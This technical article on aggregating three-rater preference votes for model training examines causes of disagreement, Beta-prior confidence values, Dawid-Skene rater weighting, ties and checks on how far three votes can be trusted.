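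Raters rejected 11% of their own explanations, and the paper reports self-identified errors on 37.6% of the 500 items. But the average number of different labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50. By the raters' own account, roughly a third of the labels beyond the first on each item were mistakes, and they kept the rest after reviewing them.

That proportion may not carry over to preference pairs. The items came from a set on which earlier raters had disagreed, and questions of logical inference have clearer right answers than questions of taste. The raters also read each other's explanations before judging their own, so some of the "errors" may be changes of mind. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds lasting habits among the same four raters. One chose "neither" most often, and another chose "contradicts" most often. Such habits would not average out within a small panel,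 though they may reflect different readings of the instructions more than different views.

Even votes that look like noise can bias the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset of 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Careless raters may therefore make a dataset too permissive. But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters may also favour strict people over lenient ones.

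The evidence suggests that raters split because of both labeling errors and real ambiguity, in proportions that differ between datasets. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels and treats the remaining conflicts as real ambiguity. This works where labels can contradict each other, but a single 2-1 vote contains no such contradiction, so a developer needs more than the vote count to tell whether the split reflects error or ambiguity.

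### Matching the response to the cause

| Likely cause | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip by one rater | Very short response time; different vote when asked again | Relabel |
| Outputs nearly equal | Ties and slight preferences | Record a tie |
| Underspecified prompt | Reasons that rest on different readings | Rewrite the prompt |
| Different tastes | Firm votes that raters repeat later | Soften the label |
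| Different values between groups | Votes that follow group membership over many pairs | Keep the votes by group |

Relabelling should cover more than the dissenting votes. If a developer asks only dissenters to reconsider, agreement can only rise, and the majority's careless mistakes stay in the data. A better approach is to ask all three raters again, or to recheck a random sample of votes, without showing anyone the earlier result. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reject relabelling for large datasets because it is expensive and the new labels would also contain mistakes. Rechecking a small sample avoids most of the cost and still shows how often raters change their minds.

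If the form didn't offer a tie, three slight preferences that split 2-1 are reasonable grounds for recording one afterwards.

Rewriting the prompt works best before anyone generates outputs. Many of the prompts that Wu and colleagues collected from image-generator users contained contradictory style words, and 28.5% mentioned the art website ArtStation. They had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts before generating the images. One prompt described the goddess Isis as both a Renaissance oil painting and a hyperrealist picture, and ChatGPT reduced it to a regal depiction of her. This made the images easier to judge, but a generator can't learn from votes on them how to handle the style requests that people make.

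If the raters have already voted, a new prompt needs new outputs and new votes, because the old outputs answer the old prompt. A developer may also want to keep some ambiguous prompts, since users will keep writing them. It then makes sense to add an output that asks what the user meant or covers both readings, and let raters compare it with the others.

A soft label suits differences in taste that have no obvious connection to who the raters are, because it doesn't record which people prefer the losing output.

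When values differ between groups, a developer who keeps each group's votes separate can train a model for each group or check whether one model serves them all. Three votes on one pair can't reveal such a division. The economist who dissented on the inflation pair may have had a personal reason, and the panel had no second economist for comparison. But if the dataset records each rater's ID and background, a developer can check whether economists choose the more exact answer across hundreds of pairs.

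Few developers can investigate every split vote in a dataset of 10,000 pairs. A developer could instead pick 200 split pairs at random, ask the raters to explain their votes in writing and to vote a second time, and use the results to set a policy for the whole dataset. If most raters reverse their votes, the developer should write clearer instructions and improve the checks before using any soft labels.

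### When everyone in the pool agrees

All of these approaches start from a split vote, so they miss disagreements between users that never show up among the raters. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the date of Malaysia's independence to show how two answers can both be acceptable. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

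Suppose three raters from the Malay Peninsula choose between an answer that gives 1957 and one that gives 1963. If all three picked 1957, the dataset would show a unanimous vote and high confidence, although many users in Sabah might prefer 1963. Adding more raters from the peninsula would not reveal the difference.

Chua and colleagues cite survey figures that suggest how large the effect could be. In a 2024 poll of young Malaysians, 49% supported keeping privileges for Malays and other indigenous groups, and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. If raters choose the answer that matches their own view, three young Malay raters will favour the privileges by majority 82% of the time and unanimously 39% of the time, even though young Malaysians as a whole are almost evenly split.

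Chua and colleagues' own experiment is weaker evidence. Twenty Malaysians judged whether answers to 107 prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three answers, and three people rated each one. On 79% of the prompts, at least two raters accepted at least two of the answers, which the researchers take as a sign that naming one winner hides valid alternatives. But raters accepted an answer 65% of the time. If they had accepted each answer independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would show the same result. The 79% therefore mostly reflects how lenient the raters were. The reasons they wrote down are better evidence that they judged from different perspectives.

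The rater pools behind well-known datasets are narrow. According to Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters all lived in the United States. Wu and colleagues used 57 raters, 37 of whom were between 25 and 35. To join, applicants ranked 300 groups of images, and quality checkers compared the results with their own choices. The researchers hired 61% of applicants, including some who disagreed with the checkers but could explain why. Such screening removes careless people, but it can also remove people whose taste differs from the checkers', so some of the agreement in the dataset may come from the hiring process.

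Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) note in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the people with a stake in the labels typically don't provide them. A developer can test how much this matters by showing a sample of pairs to people from the intended audience. The sample should include unanimous pairs, because nobody would otherwise think to check them.

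## Turning vote counts into a confidence value

Most training methods need a confidence value for each pair, which estimates how likely another rater is to side with the majority. If each pair gets three votes and ties aren't allowed, a method that uses only the counts can produce just two values, one for 3-0 votes and one for 2-1 votes. Methods that also use the raters' identities or the strength of their preferences can assign different values to different 2-1 votes.

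### Two levels, vote share and entropy

The two-level rule labels a 3-0 vote as low uncertainty and a 2-1 vote as high. That is enough for sorting pairs or choosing which ones to recheck. But a soft label needs a probability, and "high uncertainty" could mean 55% or 75%.

A cutoff on a finer measure, such as entropy, often only separates unanimous votes from split ones. In *Yor-Sarc*, Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov (2026) had three native speakers mark each of 436 short Yorùbá texts as sarcastic or not. They computed the entropy of each vote and used a cutoff of 0.5 to identify "hard cases". Three votes can produce only two entropy values, 0 and about 0.92, so any cutoff between them selects the same 73 texts with split votes. The choice of cutoff matters more in *HPSv3*, which uses 95%, because its larger panels can divide in many ways.

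An output's vote share is the fraction of raters who preferred it, so the winner's share is 1 after a 3-0 vote and 0.67 after a 2-1 vote. Vote share is easy to compute and, for an output chosen before the vote, correct on average. But the confidence value is for whichever output won, and the winner's share tends to be too high because that output was picked for having more votes. If three raters choose by coin toss, the winner gets 75% of the votes on average, but the next rater will agree with the majority only half the time. A share of 1 also implies that nobody in the pool would ever disagree, which three votes can't establish.

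Entropy measures how evenly the votes divide. For a vote share $s$ it is

$$H(s) = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s),$$

which runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. A 2-1 vote scores 0.92, close to the maximum, although one output has twice as many votes as the other. Entropy doesn't show which output won, so it can't serve as a soft label, but a developer can use it to weight pairs. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, for example, start from $1-H$, which is 1 for a 3-0 vote and 0.08 for a 2-1 vote if all raters count equally.

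Entropy computed from three votes is also too low on average. If 80% of the pool prefers one output, the true entropy is 0.72 bits. Three raters drawn from that pool split 48% of the time, giving an entropy of 0.92 bits, and agree the rest of the time, giving 0. The average is 0.44 bits.

### Adding imaginary votes

A developer knows something about $p$ before anyone votes, for instance that few pairs divide a pool 100 to 0. Cho and colleagues express such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of $p$. They use a Beta distribution with two equal parameters, whose density is proportional to

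$$p^{\,c-1}(1-p)^{\,c-1}, \qquad c > 0.$$

The equal parameters mean that neither output has an advantage before the vote, which makes sense when the order of the outputs is arbitrary. If $v$ of $n$ independent raters choose the first output, the probability of those votes is proportional to $p^{v}(1-p)^{n-v}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability, which gives

$$p^{\,v+c-1}(1-p)^{\,n-v+c-1}.$$

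This is another Beta distribution, with parameters $v+c$ and $n-v+c$. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{v+c}{n+2c}.$$

Cho and colleagues choose the mean because it has the smallest expected squared error. The mean is also the probability that the next rater picks the first output, so when $v$ is the number of votes for the majority's choice, the formula gives the confidence value directly.

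$c$ is the number of imaginary votes that each output receives before the real ones. At $c = 1$, a 3-0 vote becomes 4-1, or 0.8, and a 2-1 vote becomes 3-2, or 0.6. As $c$ approaches zero, the estimate approaches the vote share. A very large $c$ outweighs the three real votes and keeps every estimate near one half.

The value of $c$ also describes the dataset. At $c = 1$, all values of $p$ are equally common. When $c$ is below 1, most pairs have a clear favourite, and when it is above 1, most pairs divide the pool fairly evenly.

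With three votes, a poorly chosen $c$ can give worse results than adding no imaginary votes. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this on a task with three possible answers and 100 human labels per item. He drew a few labels for each item, added imaginary votes, trained a model and scored it by how far its predictions were from the full distribution of labels, so lower is better. With three real labels, adding a third of a vote per answer scored 0.159, about the same as adding nothing (0.160). Adding one vote per answer scored 0.209, because there were then as many imaginary votes as real ones. With ten real labels, both additions scored better than adding nothing.

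### Fitting c to the dataset

A developer can estimate $c$ from how often the raters were unanimous. Three raters all choose the same output with probability $p^3 + (1-p)^3$, which equals $1 - 3p(1-p)$. Under the Beta prior, the average of $p(1-p)$ is $c/(2(2c+1))$, so the expected share of unanimous votes is

$$U = 1 - \frac{3c}{2(2c+1)}.$$

Writing $S = 1-U$ for the share of split votes and solving for $c$ gives

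$$c = \frac{2S}{3-4S}.$$

The expert votes on research reports were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, so $S$ is 0.422 and $c$ is about 0.64. The confidence values are $3.64/4.29 = 0.85$ for a 3-0 vote and $2.64/4.29 = 0.62$ for a 2-1 vote. The common default of $c = 1$ is right when exactly half the pairs have split votes.

| Dataset | Split votes | Fitted $c$ | 3-0 vote | 2-1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
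| Text summaries | 37.5% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Research reports | 42.2% | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Any dataset with half its votes split | 50% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Music clips | 60% | 2.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Coin tosses | 75% | No finite value | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rows for summaries and music use the agreement rates that Broukhim and colleagues cite, and assume no ties. Three matching votes justify less confidence for music than for summaries, because music raters agree by chance more often.

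If the number of raters varies between pairs, the developer can instead use the pairwise agreement rate $a$ and set $c = (1-a)/(2a-1)$. If extra raters voted only on contested pairs, the developer should fit $c$ on the first three votes of each pair, because the extra votes would make the dataset look more divided than it is.

Fitting $c$ separately for each kind of prompt can give different confidence values to pairs with the same vote. If the two outputs win equally often, the kappas that Lv and colleagues found for law and the arts correspond to $c$ of about 0.49 and 0.94. A 3-0 vote then gives a confidence of 0.88 on a legal question and 0.81 on one about the arts.

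### What the fitted values assume

The calculation treats each vote as an independent draw from the pool, which is wrong when the raters share an influence, such as the order of the outputs. In the earlier example, the pool was evenly divided but favoured whichever output came second, and showing everyone the same order made 37% of votes unanimous. The fit would give $c = 2.6$ and a confidence value of 0.68 for a 3-0 vote, but the next rater, seeing the outputs in a random order, would agree with that vote only half the time.

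The symmetric prior also requires that the order of the two outputs be arbitrary. If a dataset always lists the stronger model's output first, the developer should either shuffle the outputs or give the two sides different numbers of imaginary votes.

The Beta shape is harder to justify, because three votes per pair are too few to test it. The 57.8% rate of unanimous votes could come from either of the two extreme cases used earlier to bound a model's accuracy: a pool of raters that divides 83 to 17 on every pair, or one that is unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. After a 3-0 vote, the next rater sides with the majority 83% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. After a 2-1 vote, the figures are 72% and 50%.

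These are the extremes for any distribution of $p$ that fits the unanimous share. The fitted value of 0.85 for unanimous votes is therefore fairly reliable if the raters are independent, but the 0.62 for split votes depends heavily on choosing a Beta distribution. A fourth vote on a sample of pairs would narrow the range of possible values for split votes.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Vote counts treat all raters as interchangeable. Dawid and Skene's model of 1979 instead assumes that each item has one true answer and that each rater reports it with their own error rates. For preference pairs, the true answer is the better output. Nobody knows the true winners or the error rates, so the method estimates each from the other:

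1. Take the majority's choice as the winner of each pair.
2. Estimate how often each rater picks the current winners.
3. Use those rates to recompute the probability that each output is the true winner.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose Mia, Noor and Tom all vote on the same 20 pairs. All three agree on 12. Tom disagrees with the other two on five, Noor on two and Mia on one. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each rater has a single accuracy across all pairs and that either output is equally likely to be the true winner.

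Mia agrees with the majority on 19 of 20 pairs (95%), Noor on 18 (90%) and Tom on 15 (75%). If the majority is treated as correct, the odds that each rater is right are 19 to 1, 9 to 1 and 3 to 1. To combine votes, the method multiplies the odds of the raters on one side and divides by the odds of those on the other. When Tom dissents, the odds for the majority's choice are $19 \times 9 / 3 = 57$ to 1, a probability of 98%. When Mia dissents, they are $9 \times 3 / 19 = 1.4$ to 1, or 59%.

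Step 2 then runs again with these probabilities instead of firm winners. Mia's dissent now counts as less of a mistake, so her estimated accuracy rises, which makes her dissent more believable. The accuracies settle at 98% for Mia, 86% for Noor and 71% for Tom.

| Lone dissenter | Pairs | Majority is right, first pass | Majority is right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Tom | 5 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
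| Noor | 2 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Mia | 1 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The method ends up giving Mia's choice a higher probability than the other two raters' choice. This may be right, but the estimate is fragile. If Mia had been the lone dissenter on one of Tom's five pairs, the final probability for the majority on her pairs would be 0.76 instead of 0.21. The method also estimates accuracy only from agreement, so two raters with the same unusual taste would look more reliable than they are.

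The probability that the majority is right is also not the confidence value. The three raters average 85% accuracy, so even when the majority is almost certainly right, another rater like them would agree with it only about 85% of the time.

### How much overlap the method needs

Mia, Noor and Tom all judged every pair. In most datasets, each rater judges only a small part of the pairs, alongside a changing set of other raters. The research-report experts cast about 1,060 votes each, and any two of them shared about 140 pairs on average. MultiPref has many more raters, who cast about 184 votes each, and any two of them shared only 2.4 pairs on average. The method can use other raters to link two who shared no pairs, but the links are weak when overlap is small.

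Huang and colleagues allowed for ties and estimated a table of error rates for each MultiPref rater, with an average reliability of 0.646. Some raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. Even if the true winners were known, an accuracy of 65% measured on ten votes would have a standard error of 15 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points on 184 votes.

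HelpSteer2 doesn't publish rater identities, so Huang and colleagues used a vote's position in the record as a substitute, treating all first votes as one rater's, all second votes as another's, and so on. Scoring patterns differed between positions, which they take as evidence that the substitute is useful. But each position can contain votes from many people, and later positions exist only for pairs with extra votes, so the differences may come from the pairs as much as from the raters.

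The number of possible answers also matters. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of making soft labels for classifiers. On 3,221 tweets with four possible labels, Dawid-Skene labels scored 71.7 out of 100, slightly better than the 71.0 for plain soft labels. On 1,480 texts with ten possible labels, Dawid-Skene labels scored 19.6 and plain soft labels scored 68.2. A full error table has 90 free numbers per rater for ten labels but only two for a choice between two outputs, so preference data should be less prone to such a drop.

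When each rater has labeled only a few examples, a developer can better estimate each rater's skill by pulling the estimates toward the average for all raters. *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024) found that models of this kind estimated people's skill at identifying species in recordings much better than models that treated each person separately. The advantage shrank as the number of labels grew.

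Another option is to create overlap between raters deliberately. Before joining the HPSv3 project, raters had to judge at least 16 of 20 image pairs correctly. The pairs came from a set of 600 that professional artists had already judged. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes treating a trained model's predictions as an additional rater's judgments of every item. For preference data, the model could be a reward model, although one trained on the same votes would repeat some of their errors.

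### When there is no true winner

More overlap doesn't help if the raters like different things. Kohli applied Dawid-Skene to two collections of content that large groups had marked as safe or unsafe. The method gave more than 99% confidence to 92% of the items in one collection and 98% in the other, which removed most of the disagreement that a soft label should preserve. In both collections, plain vote shares from as few as three raters were closer to the full panel's distribution than Dawid-Skene's output was. Kohli points out that the comparison favours vote shares because the full panel's vote shares are the standard. That standard is appropriate for a confidence value, which predicts another rater's vote.

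The choice between the two conversions can also change a model's score. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) scored hate-speech classifiers against labels made from three to six votes per comment. One classifier trained on human labels scored 0.73 against majority labels, 0.71 against Dawid-Skene labels and 0.60 against Beta estimates with $c = 1$. The Beta labels never come close to certainty, so even a correct prediction gets only partial credit. The ranking of training methods that the paper highlights stayed the same.

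Some extensions allow for close calls. GLAD, described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), gives each rater an ability $\alpha$ and each item an ease $\beta$, and sets the probability of a correct answer to $\sigma(\alpha\beta)$. When $\beta$ is near zero, even good raters are right only about half the time, so a split no longer lowers their estimated ability much. However, GLAD estimates an extra number for each pair from the same three votes, and it still assumes that one output is truly better.

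*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) offers a model that suits matters of taste better, because a careful rater can dissent without being wrong. Each rater either pays attention and votes according to $p$, or picks at random. If raters pay attention 80% of the time and 90% of the pool prefers one output, that output will receive 82% of the votes on average. The votes on one pair can't distinguish carelessness from real disagreement, so a developer would have to measure attention separately, for example with repeated comparisons.

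### Ties

When two raters choose A and one declares a tie, the developer can count the tie as half a vote for each output or drop it. Counting half votes gives A a vote share of 0.83, or 0.70 using the Beta formula with $c = 1$. Dropping the tie leaves a 2-0 vote, which raises the vote share to 1 and the Beta value to 0.75. Half votes are usually better because the third rater looked at both outputs and saw no reason to prefer A.

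Counting a tie as half a vote for each response loses information. One vote for A, one for B and one tie give the same share as three ties, even though two raters in the first case took sides. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which gives each comparison a reliability weight, has a similar ambiguity. A weight of one half makes the label uninformative, but it can mean either a true tie or a label that is as likely to be wrong as right.

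Other methods keep ties as a separate outcome. The Rao-Kupper model, which *E³mo-Bench* (2026) uses for comparisons of emotional content, extends the Bradley-Terry model with a threshold that the perceived difference between two outputs must exceed before a rater picks one. With equal scores and a threshold of 0.5, it predicts 38% of votes for each output and 24% ties. One threshold for the whole dataset is much easier to estimate than a separate tie rate for each pair.

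Huang and colleagues included "tie" as a possible true answer in their Dawid-Skene model. This raised the share of pairs classed as ties from 12% under simple voting to 29% in MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. They then dropped these pairs, which they considered ambiguous, but the tie category may also include pairs on which raters held firm, opposing views.

The tie rate also depends on whether raters compare responses directly or score them separately. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), 8.5% of direct comparisons were ties, against 19.5% of comparisons derived from separate scores. Two equal HelpSteer2 scores are therefore weaker evidence of indifference than a tie declared by a MultiPref rater.

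Counting votes in stages can hide a tie. For *SIPO* (2025), 12 people compared each pair of generated results in three groups of four. Each group produced a majority label, and the majority of those three labels became the final label. If two groups favour A by 3-1 and the third favours B by 4-0, A wins 2-1 even though the individual votes are tied 6-6.

### Strength and stated confidence

A vote count can't show how sure each rater was. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives the example of an image that every rater is 51% sure belongs in one category. They all pick that category, so the vote is unanimous. Collins and colleagues asked people for probabilities instead. With about six people per image, they obtained labels similar to those from 51 ordinary votes, though each judgment took longer.

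In preference data, the strength scale can help with this. Suppose a clear preference counts as 0.9 for the chosen output and a slight one as 0.6, and the confidence value is the average over the three raters. In the inflation pair, one rater clearly preferred A, one slightly preferred A and one slightly preferred B, which gives $(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.63$. Three slight preferences for A give 0.60, less than the 0.73 from two clear preferences for A and a slight one for B. Two slight preferences for A and a clear one for B give 0.43, which favors B even though most of the raters preferred A.

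The weights of 0.9 and 0.6 are invented, and a developer should estimate them from the data. One way is to take all the votes marked "slightly better" and count how often another rater of the same pair chose the same output, then do the same for the stronger votes. The dataset needs enough pairs with more than one rater for this, but not every rater needs to have rated such pairs.

But people use such scales differently. Wu, Li and colleagues adjust each rater's stated confidence according to how often others agreed with that rater, and keep the original figure when they have fewer than three cases to count. The adjustment helped on the tweets but not on the texts with ten labels, where raters overlapped less. *SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) lists eight ways to combine votes, stated confidence and second choices in a dataset of replies to rumours. Second choices are useful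 there because the replies have four possible labels, but when raters compare only two outputs, the second choice is always the output they didn't pick.

Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, proposes separate sliders for how much a rater supports and opposes each output, with the remainder counted as hesitation. This would distinguish a rater who sees strong points on both sides from one who has no opinion. But raters would have to give four numbers per pair, and many may have only a rough impression.

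The wording of the question determines what the answer measures. "How sure are you?" measures a rater's own doubt, while the confidence value is about how other people would answer. Someone can be certain they like the ice-cream answer and still expect half the pool to disagree. Collins and colleagues asked people to consider how 100 other workers might respond, which is closer to what the confidence value should measure.

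### Which methods add information

| Method | 3-0 vote | 2-1 vote | Information beyond the pair's vote count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level rule | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty | None |
| Vote share | 1 | 0.67 | None |
| Entropy | 0 | 0.92 | None |
| Beta mean, $c = 1$ | 0.80 | 0.60 | None |
| Beta mean, fitted $c = 0.64$ | 0.85 | 0.62 | How often raters split across the dataset |
| Dawid-Skene, example above | 0.999 | 0.21 to 0.99 | Who voted, and their record on other pairs |
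| Average of stated strengths, example above | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.43 to 0.73 | How strongly each rater felt |

(The Dawid-Skene row gives the probability that the majority's choice is the true winner, and entropy rises with uncertainty, so these rows are not on the same scale as the others.)

With three votes on every pair, the two-level rule, vote share, entropy and the Beta mean all sort the dataset into the same two groups, 3-0 and 2-1. None of them can distinguish a 2-1 vote that was a close call from one where a rater made a mistake. The choice of values still matters when they are used as training targets, because a target of 1 affects the generator differently from a target of 0.85. Fitting $c$ makes the targets more realistic for the dataset as a whole, but every 2-1 vote still gets the same value.

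The Beta formula is more useful when panels differ in size. At $c = 0.64$, it gives 0.90 for a 5-0 vote and 0.85 for a 3-0 vote, while vote share gives 1 for both.

A developer who wants to give different confidence values to pairs with the same vote count needs other information about them, such as the raters' records, the strength of their preferences or the topic. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) suggests that such information matters most when there are few votes. It compared votes on pairs of memory aids with a label that combined several kinds of preference. The winner by votes nearly always matched the winner by the combined label on pairs with more than two votes. When the researchers also included pairs with exactly two votes, the winners differed on 20% of pairs.

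## How far three votes can be trusted, and how to check

The confidence values fitted to the research reports, 0.85 for a 3-0 vote and 0.62 for a 2-1 vote, are averages over large groups of pairs. Within each group, pairs range from those that split the pool of raters almost evenly to those on which nearly all raters agree.

### How often the vote pattern misleads

Three independent raters all agree with probability $1 - 3p(1-p)$, where $p is the probability that each rater prefers a given response. The two-level rule therefore mislabels an evenly contested pair ($p = 0.5$) 25% of the time, when the vote is unanimous, and a pair with a clear favourite ($p = 0.9$) 27% of the time, when the vote is split.

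| Division of the pool | Unanimous votes | Majority label correct | Correct after 3-0 | Correct after 2-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 25% | – | – | – |
| 60 to 40 | 28% | 65% | 77% | 60% |
| 70 to 30 | 37% | 78% | 93% | 70% |
| 80 to 20 | 52% | 90% | 98% | 80% |
| 90 to 10 | 73% | 97% | 99.9% | 90% |

(A label is correct here if it names the output that most of the pool prefers.)

After a 2-1 vote, the majority label is right as often as a single rater's vote would be, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one vote's worth of evidence.

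A developer sees the votes and not $p$, so they have to infer $p$ from the votes, which requires an assumption about how common each value of $p$ is. If all values are equally common, the 95% interval for $p$ is about 0.40 to 0.99 after a 3-0 vote and 0.19 to 0.93 after a 2-1 vote, so most values of $p$ are compatible with either result. The chance that most of the pool prefers the losing output is 6% after a 3-0 vote and 31% after a 2-1 vote.

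Suppose a developer calls a pair contested when neither output has the support of more than two thirds of the pool. Under the same assumption, a third of all pairs are contested, compared with 19% of pairs with unanimous votes and 48% of pairs with split votes. More than half of the pairs that the two-level rule marks as highly uncertain are therefore not contested.

### Why the estimated variance is too small

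A developer may want a variance for each pair, either as a measure of disagreement or to put an error bar on the vote share. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that the vote share of $m$ independent raters equals the true share $p$ on average and has variance $p(1-p)/m$. With $p = 0.7$, the standard deviation is 0.26 for three raters, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 84 raters.

The formula needs $p$, which nobody knows. The usual shortcut is to put the vote share $s$ in its place and use $s(1-s)$, the plug-in variance, as an estimate of $p(1-p)$. After a 3-0 vote this estimate is 0, and after a 2-1 vote it is $2/9$. Since split votes occur with probability $3p(1-p)$, the average estimate is

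$$3p(1-p) \times \frac{2}{9} = \frac{2}{3}\,p(1-p).$$

The plug-in variance is a third too small on average, whatever $p$ is, because the votes vary less around their own average than around the pool's true share.

Multiplying by $3/2$ removes the bias, but the corrected estimate is usable only when averaged over many pairs. For a single pair, a 2-1 vote gets a variance of $1/3$, although $p(1-p)$ can never exceed $1/4$, and a 3-0 vote still gets 0. For the research reports, where 42.2% of votes were split, the corrected average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.14.

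### Raters who share a bias

All these figures assume independent votes. Suppose instead that a vendor sends each pair to a single team. On a pair that divides the whole pool evenly, half the teams prefer the longer output by 80 to 20, and the other half prefer the shorter one by the same margin. Three raters from the same team will be unanimous 52% of the time instead of 25%, and the plug-in variance will be 57% too small instead of 33%.

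If $\rho$ is the correlation between two votes on the same pair, three votes estimate $p$ about as well as $3/(1+2\rho)$ independent ones. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.36, so the three votes are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. A fourth rater from the same team would agree with a 3-0 vote 79% of the time, but a rater from the whole pool would agree only 50% of the time. A developer who draws the extra rater from the same team would therefore not notice that 3-0 votes overstate agreement in the whole pool.

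Some biases affect the whole pool of raters. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people in the United States score pairs of chatbot replies from 1 to 100. One group read the replies and another heard a synthetic voice speak them. Both groups gave higher scores to longer replies and to whichever reply came second. Adding raters from such a pool would give a more precise estimate of the preference for longer replies but would not remove it. The confidence value could still predict the next rater's vote well, so no check based on votes from the same pool would reveal the bias.

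In the same experiment, preferences seemed to depend heavily on a condition that all raters in a group shared, which was whether they read or heard the replies. With about nine raters per reply in each group, readers and listeners preferred the same reply on 53 of 100 prompts, which is close to chance. Two groups of readers would also have disagreed on some close pairs, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only clear winners. Even so, a precise estimate of what readers prefer may be a poor guide to what listeners prefer.

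### From one pair to ten thousand

In a dataset of 10,000 pairs that all have $p = 0.7$, the majority labels would match the pool's preference on about 7,840, or 78%. A developer who keeps only unanimous votes would have 3,700 pairs left, of which 3,430, or 93%, have the right label. The 6,300 discarded pairs would include 4,410 correct labels.

Removing pairs with a dissenting vote improves the labels here even though all the pairs are equally clear, because a split vote is more likely than a unanimous one to pick the wrong winner by chance. More accurate labels after filtering are therefore not evidence that the remaining pairs are easier.

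In real datasets, some pairs divide raters more evenly than others. Under the Beta distribution fitted to the research reports, the majority label is wrong on about 15% of pairs: 4% of those with unanimous votes and 30% of those with split votes. Discarding split votes would remove about five in six of the wrong labels, but also 42% of all pairs. If every pair instead divided the pool 83 to 17, which fits the unanimous share equally well, filtering would reduce the error rate from 8% to 1%. Filtering helps whichever distribution is assumed, but the size of the benefit depends on that assumption.

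A signal that is weak on each pair can still sort a large dataset, because the errors on individual pairs average out. If all values of $p$ are equally common, as assumed earlier, the more popular output is preferred by an average of 81% of the pool on pairs with unanimous votes and 69% on pairs with split votes. With thousands of pairs in each group, the true averages will be very close to these figures, even though any one pair may be far from its group's average.

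If a developer picks one unanimous pair and one split pair at random, the unanimous pair will be the less contested of the two 75% of the time. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, about 3,330 would be contested by the two-thirds standard, and about 2,410 of those would have split votes. Rechecking only the pairs with split votes, which make up half the dataset, would therefore find 72% of the contested pairs.

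Kohli measured the strength of this signal on real labels by drawing a few at random from the 100 on each of his three-answer items and comparing their entropy with that of the full set. The correlation was 0.44 with three labels, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with twenty. For choices between two outputs, the correlation between whether three votes split and $p(1-p)$ is 0.45 under the uniform assumption, almost the same as his three-label result. Three votes therefore account for about a fifth of the variation in disagreement across pairs. A model can combine the weak signals from many items, and Kohli's network, trained on three labels per item, predicted disagreement on new items with a correlation of 0.57.

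Finer scales don't remove the need for more raters. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly estimated how much of the variation in average scores came from differences between replies rather than between raters. The share was 0.24 for a single rater and 0.74 for about nine. The standard formula for larger panels gives 0.49 for three raters, so the average scores from two separate panels of three would correlate at about that level.

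### Predicting a fourth vote

The cheapest check uses existing votes. A developer can hide one vote per pair, compute the confidence value from the others, and see how often the hidden vote agrees with their majority. Three votes per pair are too few for this, because hiding one leaves only two, but MultiPref has four.

Each of the four votes can be hidden in turn and compared with the majority of the other three. If the full vote is 4-0, the other three are always unanimous and the hidden vote always matches them. If it is 3-1, hiding the dissenting vote leaves a 3-0 vote that it disagrees with, while hiding any other vote leaves a 2-1 majority that it agrees with. If it is 2-2, hiding any vote leaves a 2-1 majority for the opposite side.

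Here is the check on 1,000 invented pairs without ties:

| Full vote | Pairs | Hidden vote agrees with a 3-0 majority | Hidden vote agrees with a 2-1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-0 | 500 | 2,000 of 2,000 | – |
| 3-1 | 310 | 0 of 310 | 930 of 930 |
| 2-2 | 190 | – | 0 of 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 of 2,310 (87%) | 930 of 1,690 (55%) |

The panels of three are unanimous in 2,310 of 4,000 cases (57.8%), as with the research reports. The Beta formula would therefore give a confidence of 0.85 for unanimous panels and 0.62 for 2-1 panels. The first value is close to the observed 87%, but the second is too high, since only 55% of hidden votes agreed with a 2-1 majority.

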